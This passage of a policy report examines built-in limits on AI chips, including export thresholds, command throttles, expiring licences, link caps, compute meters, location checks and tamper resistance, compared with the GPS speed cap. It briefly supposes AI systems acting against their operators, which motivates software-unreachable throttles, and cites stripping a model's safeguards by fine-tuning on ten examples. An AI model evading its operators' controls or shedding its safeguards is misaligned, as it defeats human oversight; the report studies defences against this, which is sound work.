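Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, which had the same processing score but links of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it made the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 900. A chip needed a licence only if it met both the processing and link-speed tests, so slower links were enough to avoid the requirement, much as a speed limit alone was enough to keep a GPS receiver outside the old entry.

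The chip rule required makers to build in the limit more firmly than the GPS entry did. It covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed link speed, so a restriction the buyer could remove with new software would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia said the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit.

The slower links mattered only when chips had to exchange data. Suppose a training run spends a fraction $f$ of its time on such exchanges, and the link speed drops from $B$ to $B'$. If the chips can't calculate while they wait, the run takes longer by a factor of

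$$(1-f) + f\,\frac{B}{B'}$$

With $f$ at 20 percent, a run takes 10 percent longer on A800s than on A100s, and 25 percent longer on H800s than on H100s. Software can hide part of the delay by exchanging data while the chips calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which competed with leading Western models, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Bureau closed the gap by dropping the link test, so any chip with a score of at least 4,800 needed a licence, however slow its links were. It also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small, efficient chips. The same A800 and H800 chips now needed licences.

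| Chip | Processing score | Link speed | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | no | yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 GB/s | not yet on sale | no |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the new rule, this time keeping the fast links and cutting the processing speed. Its score of about 2,370 is just under 2,400, where a second, lower tier of controls began for chips of its density. The US government required a licence for the H20 anyway in April 2025.

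The government has since decided to allow China to buy the H200, which is more powerful than any chip in the table. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but don't seem to have weakened China's drive to make its own chips.

### Throttles that slow a chip on command

An H20 is slow from the day it leaves the factory, whereas a chip with a throttle would run at full speed until someone had a reason to slow it down. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed four throttles for a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. They worried about both malicious users and AI systems that act against their operators, so they put the controls in circuits that software on the machine can't reach.

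The throttles restrict the chip's access to memory, not its calculations. A GPU has thousands of small calculating units. Data reaches them from separate memory chips through the L2 cache, a smaller, faster store that all the units share. It often also passes through shared memory, an even smaller store beside each group of units. If any of these paths is too narrow or too slow, the units sit idle.

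The effect depends on what a language model is doing. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and the chip reuses the same data many times. In the second phase, decode, the model produces the answer one token (roughly a word) at a time. The chip then does little calculation for each piece of data it fetches, so it is harder to keep the chip busy during fetching delays.

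Ma and Forzani simulated both phases on a model of the A100. The table shows each throttle at its strongest setting, which cuts a resource to an eighth of its normal level or multiplies a delay by eight. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

| Throttle | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Clock cycles to take full effect | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less L2 capacity | 80% | 3% | about 80,000 | 5,120 |
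| Slower replies from L2 | 66% | 19% | 5,000–7,000 | 10,400 |
| Less access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | about 5,000 | none |
| Longer delay in reaching L2 | 3% | 80% | not measured | 10,680 |

A loss of 80 percent means the same work takes five times as long. No single throttle slows both phases that much, so a chip would need at least two.

The throttles act quickly and take up very little of the chip. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds (the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds looks like a mistake). If a flip-flop takes about 25 transistors, the flip-flops for all four throttles would use roughly 0.001% of the A100's 54 billion transistors. This estimate leaves out the surrounding logic, which is also small.

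The throttles also slowed six programs unrelated to language models far less when Ma and Forzani tested them, in areas such as graphics and scientific computing. The main exception was a physics simulation that also depends on shared memory. Switching off some of the calculating units, however, slowed nearly every program. The throttles therefore don't have to detect AI software, unlike Nvidia's hash-rate limiter, which had to detect Ethereum mining.

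The results are promising, but nobody has built the throttles into a real chip. The A100 dates from 2020, and the exact slowdowns would differ on newer GPUs, though their memory systems are similar. Ma and Forzani did not settle what would trigger a throttle, but they suggest either a detector on the chip, which would depend on advances in understanding what AI models are doing internally, or a signed command from a trusted authority. A throttled chip can still run the same model, only more slowly. Ma and Forzani argue that the slowdown would give people time to investigate, or force the AI to switch to a weaker model.

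### Licences that expire

In 2024, two American think tanks published influential proposals for building controls into AI chips. Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) suggested that a secure module on the chip could report how the owner was using the chip. At RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed limits on links between chips and a scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip works fully only while it has a valid digital licence.

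As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a licence would work in four steps:

1. A regulator writes a short file with the chip's identity number, a licence number and the amount of computing allowed. It signs the file with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a public key that its maker stored permanently in the hardware. It also checks that the file is for this chip and that the licence is a new one.
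3. A meter on the chip subtracts each piece of work from the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads another licence.

Ansari reports that under the RAND scheme, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 percent of its normal performance.

Clock cycles may be the simplest thing to meter, because they are easy to count and roughly track how much computing the chip has done. A chip running at 1,410 MHz completes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles in 30 days, so a regulator that wanted monthly renewals would issue licences that each covered about that many cycles. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, it would have to issue a licence every 26 seconds on average. Computers could easily issue them at that rate, but a fault in the system could stop an entire data centre.

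James Petrie, one of O'Gara's co-authors, has proposed spreading the check across the chip in thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential circuit. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is too few once designers add the protections that payment cards need.

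Intel already sells a version of the idea called Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences that unlock extra features on their Intel chips. But those customers chose to pay for the features, while a government licence could turn off a chip that somebody had already bought. Ansari therefore considers the main objection political, since whoever issues the licences could shut down data centres in other countries. Petrie and others have suggested requiring approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

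### Limits on links between chips

The A800's links were slower wherever its owner used them. The proposed link limits would instead let a chip communicate at full speed with some chips but not others, so a buyer could run a small cluster but not combine several into a large one. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions.

In a fixed set, the maker assembles a group of chips that exchange data quickly with one another but very slowly with anything outside the group. The Bureau once asked for comments on limiting outside transfers to 1 GB/s. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100's links could carry that much data in about 0.2 seconds, but at 1 GB/s it would take more than three minutes. Conventional training repeatedly exchanges data on this scale.

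The other version is an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of the chips it connects to, and communicates with only a limited number of them. A regulator could raise the cap for an owner it trusted. An adjustable cap also makes repairs easier. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and it is hard to let the owner of a fixed set replace a chip without also letting them add more.

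The check could run in the AI chips or in the network switches between them, but neither can monitor the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips and limiting the cluster by controlling the supply of encryption keys. The H100 can already encrypt traffic to its host computer, but not over its fast links to other GPUs. Nvidia advertises encryption over those links for Blackwell, the next generation. This encryption is meant to protect customers' data, but a link limit could use the same circuits.

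Link limits may become less useful as training methods change. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models. Ansari also found no analysis of which link speed would prevent frontier training while allowing ordinary scientific supercomputing, so a regulator would have little basis for choosing a limit.

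### Meters that count computation

Some AI laws set thresholds for the total computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶, until the government revoked it in January 2025. Regulators have no independent way to check the figures developers report, but meters on chips could provide one.

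An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40 percent of that, reaching the EU threshold takes

$$\frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{10}\ \text{chip-seconds}$$

or about 29 days for 10,000 chips. Each chip does only a ten-thousandth of the work, so its own count can't show that the run has crossed the threshold. Somebody has to collect signed reports from all the chips and add them up without counting anything twice.

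The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and data sent over its links. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the cheapest option but the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. Petrie's security blocks could also serve as meters. A third design routes all data to and from the AI chip through a second processor in a sealed enclosure. The published proposals don't establish how much this would slow the chip down.

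A meter becomes a cap only when a chip combines it with a licence or with a rule to stop at a certain count. Either way, the right number keeps changing, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, and a model can also improve after training if its users run it with more computation for each answer.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are the proposal closest to use. GPS would be a poor way to do them, because its signals often can't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

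Most proposals instead time a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server is at most

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Each millisecond therefore allows up to 150 km. Unlike a GPS receiver, the chip doesn't have to correct for its own clock, because one server times the whole trip.

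Suppose a company says that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. If the chips reply to the server within 10 milliseconds, they must be less than 1,500 km from Singapore. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chips can't be there. A slow reply could mean that the chips are far away or that the network is busy. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a chip as being in a forbidden place if they can't rule out that it's there.

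*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a more recent report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET favours timed messages backed by physical inspections, which it expects to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. But it warns that such checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

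A chip can't reply while it is switched off. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method therefore gives little information during shipping and storage. It is also awkward for data centres that stay disconnected from the internet for security.

Engineers are working on variations of location verification. A source in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check that their neighbours are still there. This would reveal if some had been moved, without disclosing where any of them were. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identify a GPU by small physical irregularities in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised up to 100 percent of the GPUs in small tests.

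### How tamper-resistant would it have to be?

Chip security normally protects the owner from outsiders, but a limit built into an AI chip would have to work against the owner, who has the chip in its own building for years. Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at the factory and runs only firmware with a valid signature. Those features protect cloud customers from one another, and Nvidia did not design them to withstand a physical attack on the GPU.

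How much protection is enough depends on who the owner is. Ansari distinguishes three kinds:

- Companies that want to avoid costs or paperwork would mostly try software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle stop them.
- Well-funded groups outside government could also attack selected chips physically, so designers would need the stronger protections used in payment cards.
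- Governments with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on an individual chip, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari worries more about a state interfering with the design or manufacture of a whole production run.

Ansari recommends aiming for evidence of tampering, rather than perfect resistance, when the adversary is a government. International nuclear inspectors take a similar approach, using records and site visits to detect cheating they can't physically prevent. For AI chips, this would require inspectors to have access to the data centre, so it would work under a treaty but not for chips that smugglers had already hidden.

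The strongest designs put the security circuits in a sealed enclosure that erases its keys, or permanently disables the chip, if someone opens it. But AI chips produce a lot of heat, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that the enclosure must not interfere with cooling. An enclosure that reacted to ordinary maintenance would also destroy expensive equipment.

### What exists in December 2026

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has production systems or working prototypes, and a "near-term" one could be built without new fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The table combines these April 2026 ratings with the state of each mechanism at the end of that year.

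| Mechanism | Where the limit or check operates | What it restricts | Ansari's rating | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-down chip | in the chip as sold | processing or link speed | currently deployable, as part of export controls | Nvidia has sold several models |
| Throttle on command | circuits in the memory system | speed, mainly for AI work | requires R&D | simulated on a modelled A100 |
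| Expiring licence | security circuits on the chip | most or all computing | requires R&D | Intel licenses extra features commercially |
| Link limit | AI chips or network equipment | size of a cluster | speculative on the chip, near-term outside it | proposals only |
| Usage meter | counters on the chip | nothing by itself | requires R&D | ordinary counters ship in the H100 |
| Location check | chip and landmark servers | nothing by itself | near-term in software | Nvidia says its GPUs can already collect the data |

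The entry on Nvidia's location data comes from Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work started in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In the meantime, companies keep installing chips without such controls, which favours location checks and other measures that makers can add to existing chips through software.

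The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, also concerns location. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced covered chips in entry 3A090 and the related entry 4A090. It required "chip security mechanisms" before export and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The options include software, firmware, hardware, physical measures and periodic audits at the buyer's site, so an exporter might comply without changing the chip. Rehman,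 who says she has no legal experience, objects that the audits could be announced in advance and that a year is too long.

The bill would not create a speed limit for AI chips. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version. Under that clause, nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

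The industry has disputed whether even the location checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could implement the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account, but his account fits what the company has said publicly about the location data its GPUs can collect.

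Congress may pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the final text could appear within days. As of 5 December, neither the defence bill nor the chip measures had become law.

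The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the final text defines that class by performance figures, Nvidia will again have a reason to design a chip that falls just below them.

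## Which lessons carry over from GPS receivers to AI chips?

The GPS cap shows that makers will build a limit into a product to avoid export licensing, and may keep it for decades. Nvidia's cut-down chips suggest that the same incentive works on AI chipmakers. The choice of threshold is much harder to copy. A speed of 515 m/s means the same thing on every receiver and every year, but what a given amount of computation can achieve depends on how many chips share the work and how good the algorithms are. In some ways AI chips are easier to control than receivers, because few companies make them and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

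### Who has made the comparison?

Hardly anyone seems to have compared the speed and altitude cap itself with limits on AI chips. The nearest published comparison is about Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) responds to more than 1,200 employees of AI companies who had asked the US government for tools to pace AI development. It argues that Selective Availability was a useful stopgap while the Pentagon developed regional jamming and a better military signal. Selective Availability became less effective because it only made the civilian signal worse, in a predictable way that engineers could measure and correct. Encryption, which withheld the military signal altogether, held up much better.

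The distinction between degrading a device and disabling it is useful for chips too. The A800's slower links only degraded the chip, and software could hide part of the delay. A GPS receiver above its limit gives no position, so its user has no output to correct.

Porteous and Kaplan expect global restrictions on AI to give way to targeted ones, such as checking customers and refusing service to known bad actors. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, because the US government built and controlled GPS, while AI has no single programme office or chokepoint, and models improve far faster than satellites did. The lack of a chokepoint is less true of chips than of models, since so few companies can make the chips.

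Other writers cite restrictions on devices in general. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points to iPhones that block unauthorised apps, Google servers that check their own chips for tampering, and a security module that helps prevent cheating in multiplayer games. Aguirre likewise compares his proposed caps on computation to the security features in phones. These examples show that the basic technology works, but they are weak evidence that it would withstand tampering by a determined owner. CNAS warns that commercial versions aren't usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

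The GPS cap is a closer precedent for proposals that would make a chip easier to export if it has a built-in limit. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes tying export terms to approved security features, and cites the existing performance thresholds for AI chips as precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could allow exports of chips with limited networking to countries that can't receive normal ones. GPS receiver makers have operated under much the same terms since the 1990s, though neither proposal seems to rely on their example.

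*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) argues that control regimes like CoCom expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. It also argues that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The GPS receiver rules are a partial exception to the pattern of expansion, since governments loosened them in 1991 and again in 2016.

### Nvidia's objections and other criticism

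Nvidia made its main public objection in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The company argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It noted that its GPUs run in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read the traffic it encrypted, and in which researchers found serious flaws. Supporters of on-chip controls had compared them to the "find my phone" feature. Nvidia replied that phone owners control that feature themselves, whereas a kill switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

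The company had a commercial reason to say this emphatically. That summer China had accused it of selling chips with location tracking and remote shutdown, according to Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). China cited unnamed American experts, but even a rumour may put off foreign buyers.

The GPS cap is a counterexample to the claim in Nvidia's post that hard-coded controls are "always a bad idea". Nobody seems to have used the cap to switch off other people's receivers, because it accepts no outside commands. (Someone could trigger it by transmitting fake satellite signals, but anyone able to do that can already misdirect the receiver.) Nvidia's own H20 also has a fixed limit. Nvidia's objection is much more convincing against chips that accept remote commands.

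The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that disabling a chip in a hospital or a power station could kill people if the system around it has no safe way to shut down. Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that letting American officials track and disable the world's most valuable chips would transfer enormous power to the United States, and that other countries would be unlikely to accept it. Neither argument applies in the same way to a fixed cap, since nobody can change it after the sale.

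Supporters reply that location checks do much less than critics fear. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the software could not slow a chip or turn it off, even if someone moved the chip abroad.

Nvidia has made considerable progress on location tracking since 2025. In March 2026 its industry association still doubted that tracking was feasible, but on 30 November Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install tracking software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses data including message delays to assess whether they are where they should be.

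The argument over disabling chips will probably continue. In 2025, Reuters reported in *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling* that Representative Bill Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The current bill does not require this, but Foster now plans a stricter one for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America.

### What the device can measure

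A GPS receiver has to compute its speed anyway, so a speed cap needs no extra sensor. An AI chip can also measure its own work, and Ansari describes proposals to add logic to the H100's existing counters that would enforce a maximum set by a licence. This logic would be the closest equivalent to the test in a receiver's firmware.

A high operation count mostly shows that a chip has been used heavily, but a government wants to know what it was used for. A chip multiplies large tables of numbers, and the arithmetic looks much the same whether it is training a chatbot or a model that designs proteins. A GPS receiver can't detect what it is being used for either, but high speed alone rules out nearly everything except rockets.

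A count kept by one AI chip cannot cover a whole cluster, whereas a GPS receiver on a missile measures the speed of the entire missile. The GPS cap doesn't show how to solve this problem, because it never required a receiver to have information about other receivers.

### Who is above the threshold?

The speed limit affects so few customers that makers could build it into all their receivers. A cap on AI chips could also leave most people unaffected if governments aimed it at very large clusters. O'Gara and colleagues write that only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and they want rules to focus on those developers rather than on start-ups and universities.

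The developers that train AI on large clusters are also among the chip industry's biggest customers. A chip maker that refused to serve them would lose much of its business, while a GPS receiver maker that refused to serve rockets lost only a small part of its sales. Nearly everything done on large clusters is also legal. The same model may help one user fix a security flaw and another exploit it, so even with a perfect record of the training, no one could tell civil AI from dangerous AI.

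Deciding which chips a rule should cover is also hard. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves open what counts as an AI chip and whether gaming GPUs should be exempt. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international agreements, leaves gaming GPUs and ordinary processors for later research. The American thresholds have begun to cover some general-purpose processors, according to CSET's *A Growing Yard*. Chip factories must watch for designs with more than 50 billion transistors and a special kind of fast memory, but general-purpose processors rarely use that memory, so the check works poorly for them.

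Dangerous uses can also stay below the threshold, as cruise missiles stay below the speed and altitude limits on GPS receivers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes experiments in which Qi and colleagues removed a commercial model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. A cap on training computation low enough to prevent this would also prevent nearly everything else that people do with the chips.

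### One receiver or thousands of chips

A single leak can defeat the GPS cap because a missile needs only one receiver that works at its speed and altitude. Training a leading AI model can take more than 100,000 chips, so a government can tolerate some leaked chips.

A smuggling case gives a rough idea of how many chips could leak. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or 5 percent of what a frontier developer might use. But if all of them were H100s and ended up in one data centre, they could do 10²⁵ operations in about two months. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts the training of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, at about that many operations. So leaks on this scale would matter little at the frontier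 but a lot to anyone trying to keep older abilities from spreading.

The large number of chips also makes a limit harder to defeat only if each chip must be unlocked separately. Suppose removing a limit takes a technician one day per device. A missile builder who needs one receiver then needs one day, but the owner of 100,000 chips needs 100,000 days, which is about 450 years of work for one person. If the limit is in software, one file may unlock every chip, as happened with Nvidia's mining limiter. This is the main reason to put at least part of a limit in the chip's circuits.

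Leaks are also easier with AI chips because a customer in one country can rent chips in another, whereas a GPS receiver has to be on the missile. ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* notes that renting lets companies use chips they could not import. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule against such arrangements, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). A cap on a chip's speed would still affect a remote customer, but a location check would not detect the rental, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be.

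### Suppliers

Few companies and countries control the supply of advanced AI chips, which is probably the best argument that a limit on them could work. According to CNAS, building controls into all of the most advanced chips would require cooperation from only a small number of allied countries. By contrast, a satellite builder who needs an uncapped GPS receiver can choose from makers on several continents, or write the software.

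Control over the factories even gives the United States some influence on foreign designs. In 2022 the Chinese company Biren, which had its chips made in Taiwan, advertised one with links of 640 GB/s, above the new American limit of 600. Hackaday's *Chinese Chips Are Being Artificially Slowed to Dodge US Export Regulations* (2022) reports that Biren's website then gave figures between 448 and 512. Some researchers suspected that the company was disabling parts of the chip in a way it could later reverse. Engineers also complained that there were several ways to calculate the link speed, an ambiguity that a GPS receiver's limit in metres per second does not have.

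This advantage may not last. American companies dominated the receiver market when the GPS limit appeared, but no longer do. Restrictions also give buyers a reason to look elsewhere. CSET warns that Chinese companies may switch to domestically designed processors for fear of losing access to American ones.

### What a buyer gains by removing the limit

Most owners of GPS receivers would gain nothing by removing the cap, but the owner of a large AI cluster could gain a great deal. Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips with a software limit that halves their speed, and a full-speed chip costs $30,000. Removing the limit would add as much computing power as 5,000 full-speed chips, worth $150 million, so the company could afford to spend a few million dollars on the attempt.

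Physical security makes tampering harder. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's secret key is on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. An attacker would need highly specialised tools, though the stakes may be high enough for someone to get them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates licences added to today's chips through firmware as very unlikely to be secure against governments, and suggests backing them up with security cameras.

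Large buyers also depend on the chip maker for repairs, updates and the next generation of chips, and a cloud company that broke an export rule could lose its supply. That risk should deter an established business much more than a front company or a government that already expects to get no more chips.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on tamper-proof controls, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that no credible attempt to break them would succeed. The GPS cap fell far short of that standard, but it didn't need to meet it because so few people wanted to remove the cap.

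### Changing the threshold later

Governments cannot update the cap in receivers that people already own. Even in new products, Trimble took about 20 years to raise its speed limit from 515 to 600 m/s. The delay did little harm because the right limit hardly changed.

A threshold for AI would need frequent changes, and CNAS proposes delivering them as software updates. Chips could require the latest version to run. According to Gomes, the flexHEG design goes further by letting different parties set the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

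But Nvidia and Kellerman object to chips that accept new limits from outside. An attacker who stole the keys could slow down thousands of data centres, and a foreign buyer would have to trust whoever held the keys. The GPS cap avoids this risk because nobody can change it. An adjustable limit is more useful, but designers of AI chips can't easily make one as safe as a fixed limit.

Many chips already in use will never have the new controls. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of leaded petrol, where governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a transition of several years. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the limit, older chips would make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. During the transition, anyone who wanted to avoid the limit could buy older chips second-hand.

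### Inspection

A customs officer can't tell a capped GPS receiver from an uncapped one, and after the sale the receiver could be anywhere. A data centre with 100,000 chips is far easier to find and visit, because it stays in one place and uses a lot of electricity. If chips are designed to show permanent signs of tampering, as CNAS also recommends, occasional visits might be enough to detect it.

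Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a fraction $p$ of the chips show tampering and an inspector examines $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 1 percent of the chips have been tampered with and inspectors examine 300 at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was altered. An owner who needed to alter thousands of chips would have a good chance of being caught, whereas a random check would almost certainly miss one altered receiver among millions. The calculation assumes that the owner declares all the chips and lets the inspectors choose which ones to examine. Random inspections don't help with a hidden data centre or a country that refuses entry.

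### A cap on computation that drifts

*How to Catch a GPU* explains that a computation threshold can be a rate, in operations per second, or a total number of operations. For example, if every chip had to stop after 10²² operations each year until the next year began, an H100 training a model at 40 percent of its full speed would reach the limit after about 290 days.

Suppose also that the government wants to prevent the training of models with a particular dangerous ability, which today takes 10²⁶ operations. An owner with 1,000 chips can do 10²⁵ operations a year, so the training would take ten years. It would take two years with 5,000 chips and one year with 10,000, even though every chip obeys the cap. The cap on each chip therefore doesn't stop anyone who can buy enough chips or wait long enough.

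Better algorithms make this worse. If developers find ways to reach the same ability with a third of the computation each year (an assumed rate), the number of chips needed after $t$ years is

$$N = \frac{10^{26}}{10^{22} \times 3^t} = \frac{10{,}000}{3^t}$$

The table compares this with the number of chips needed for a frontier training run, assuming that such a run also takes 10²⁶ operations at the start and that its compute then grows fourfold each year. O'Gara and colleagues report roughly that growth rate for the past decade.

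| Years after the cap | Chips needed for the dangerous ability | Chips needed for a frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 160,000 |
| 3 | 370 | 640,000 |
| 5 | 41 | about 10 million |

After five years, a small company could train the model the government wanted to prevent. The government could keep the requirement at 10,000 chips by cutting the cap each year to a third of its previous level, but by then each H100 could work for only about 29 hours a year. That limit would also stop a weather service whose programs had not become more efficient.

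The last column shows that the same cap becomes stricter for anyone trying to keep up with the leading developers. Whether the cap grows weaker or stronger therefore depends on the government's goal. A fixed cap soon stops working if the goal is to block a specific ability, such as help with making a biological weapon. It may work for longer if the goal is to keep a rival behind the frontier, provided that the frontier still depends on ever larger training runs.

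According to CSIS, a 2025 American rule on chip exports aimed to keep a middle tier of countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule defined as a fixed 10²⁶ operations. If the actual frontier grew fourfold a year, it would have reached ten times that figure in about 20 months. The government withdrew the rule after four months.

A speed threshold has neither problem. A missile builder can't get around it by using more receivers, because every receiver on the missile moves at the same speed. Better software doesn't reduce the speed the missile needs, either. A simple ballistic missile with a range of 300 km needed about 1,700 m/s in 1991 and still does. The threshold therefore separates such missiles from aircraft as well as it ever did, although many of the weapons that now use satellite navigation fly at a tenth of the threshold speed.
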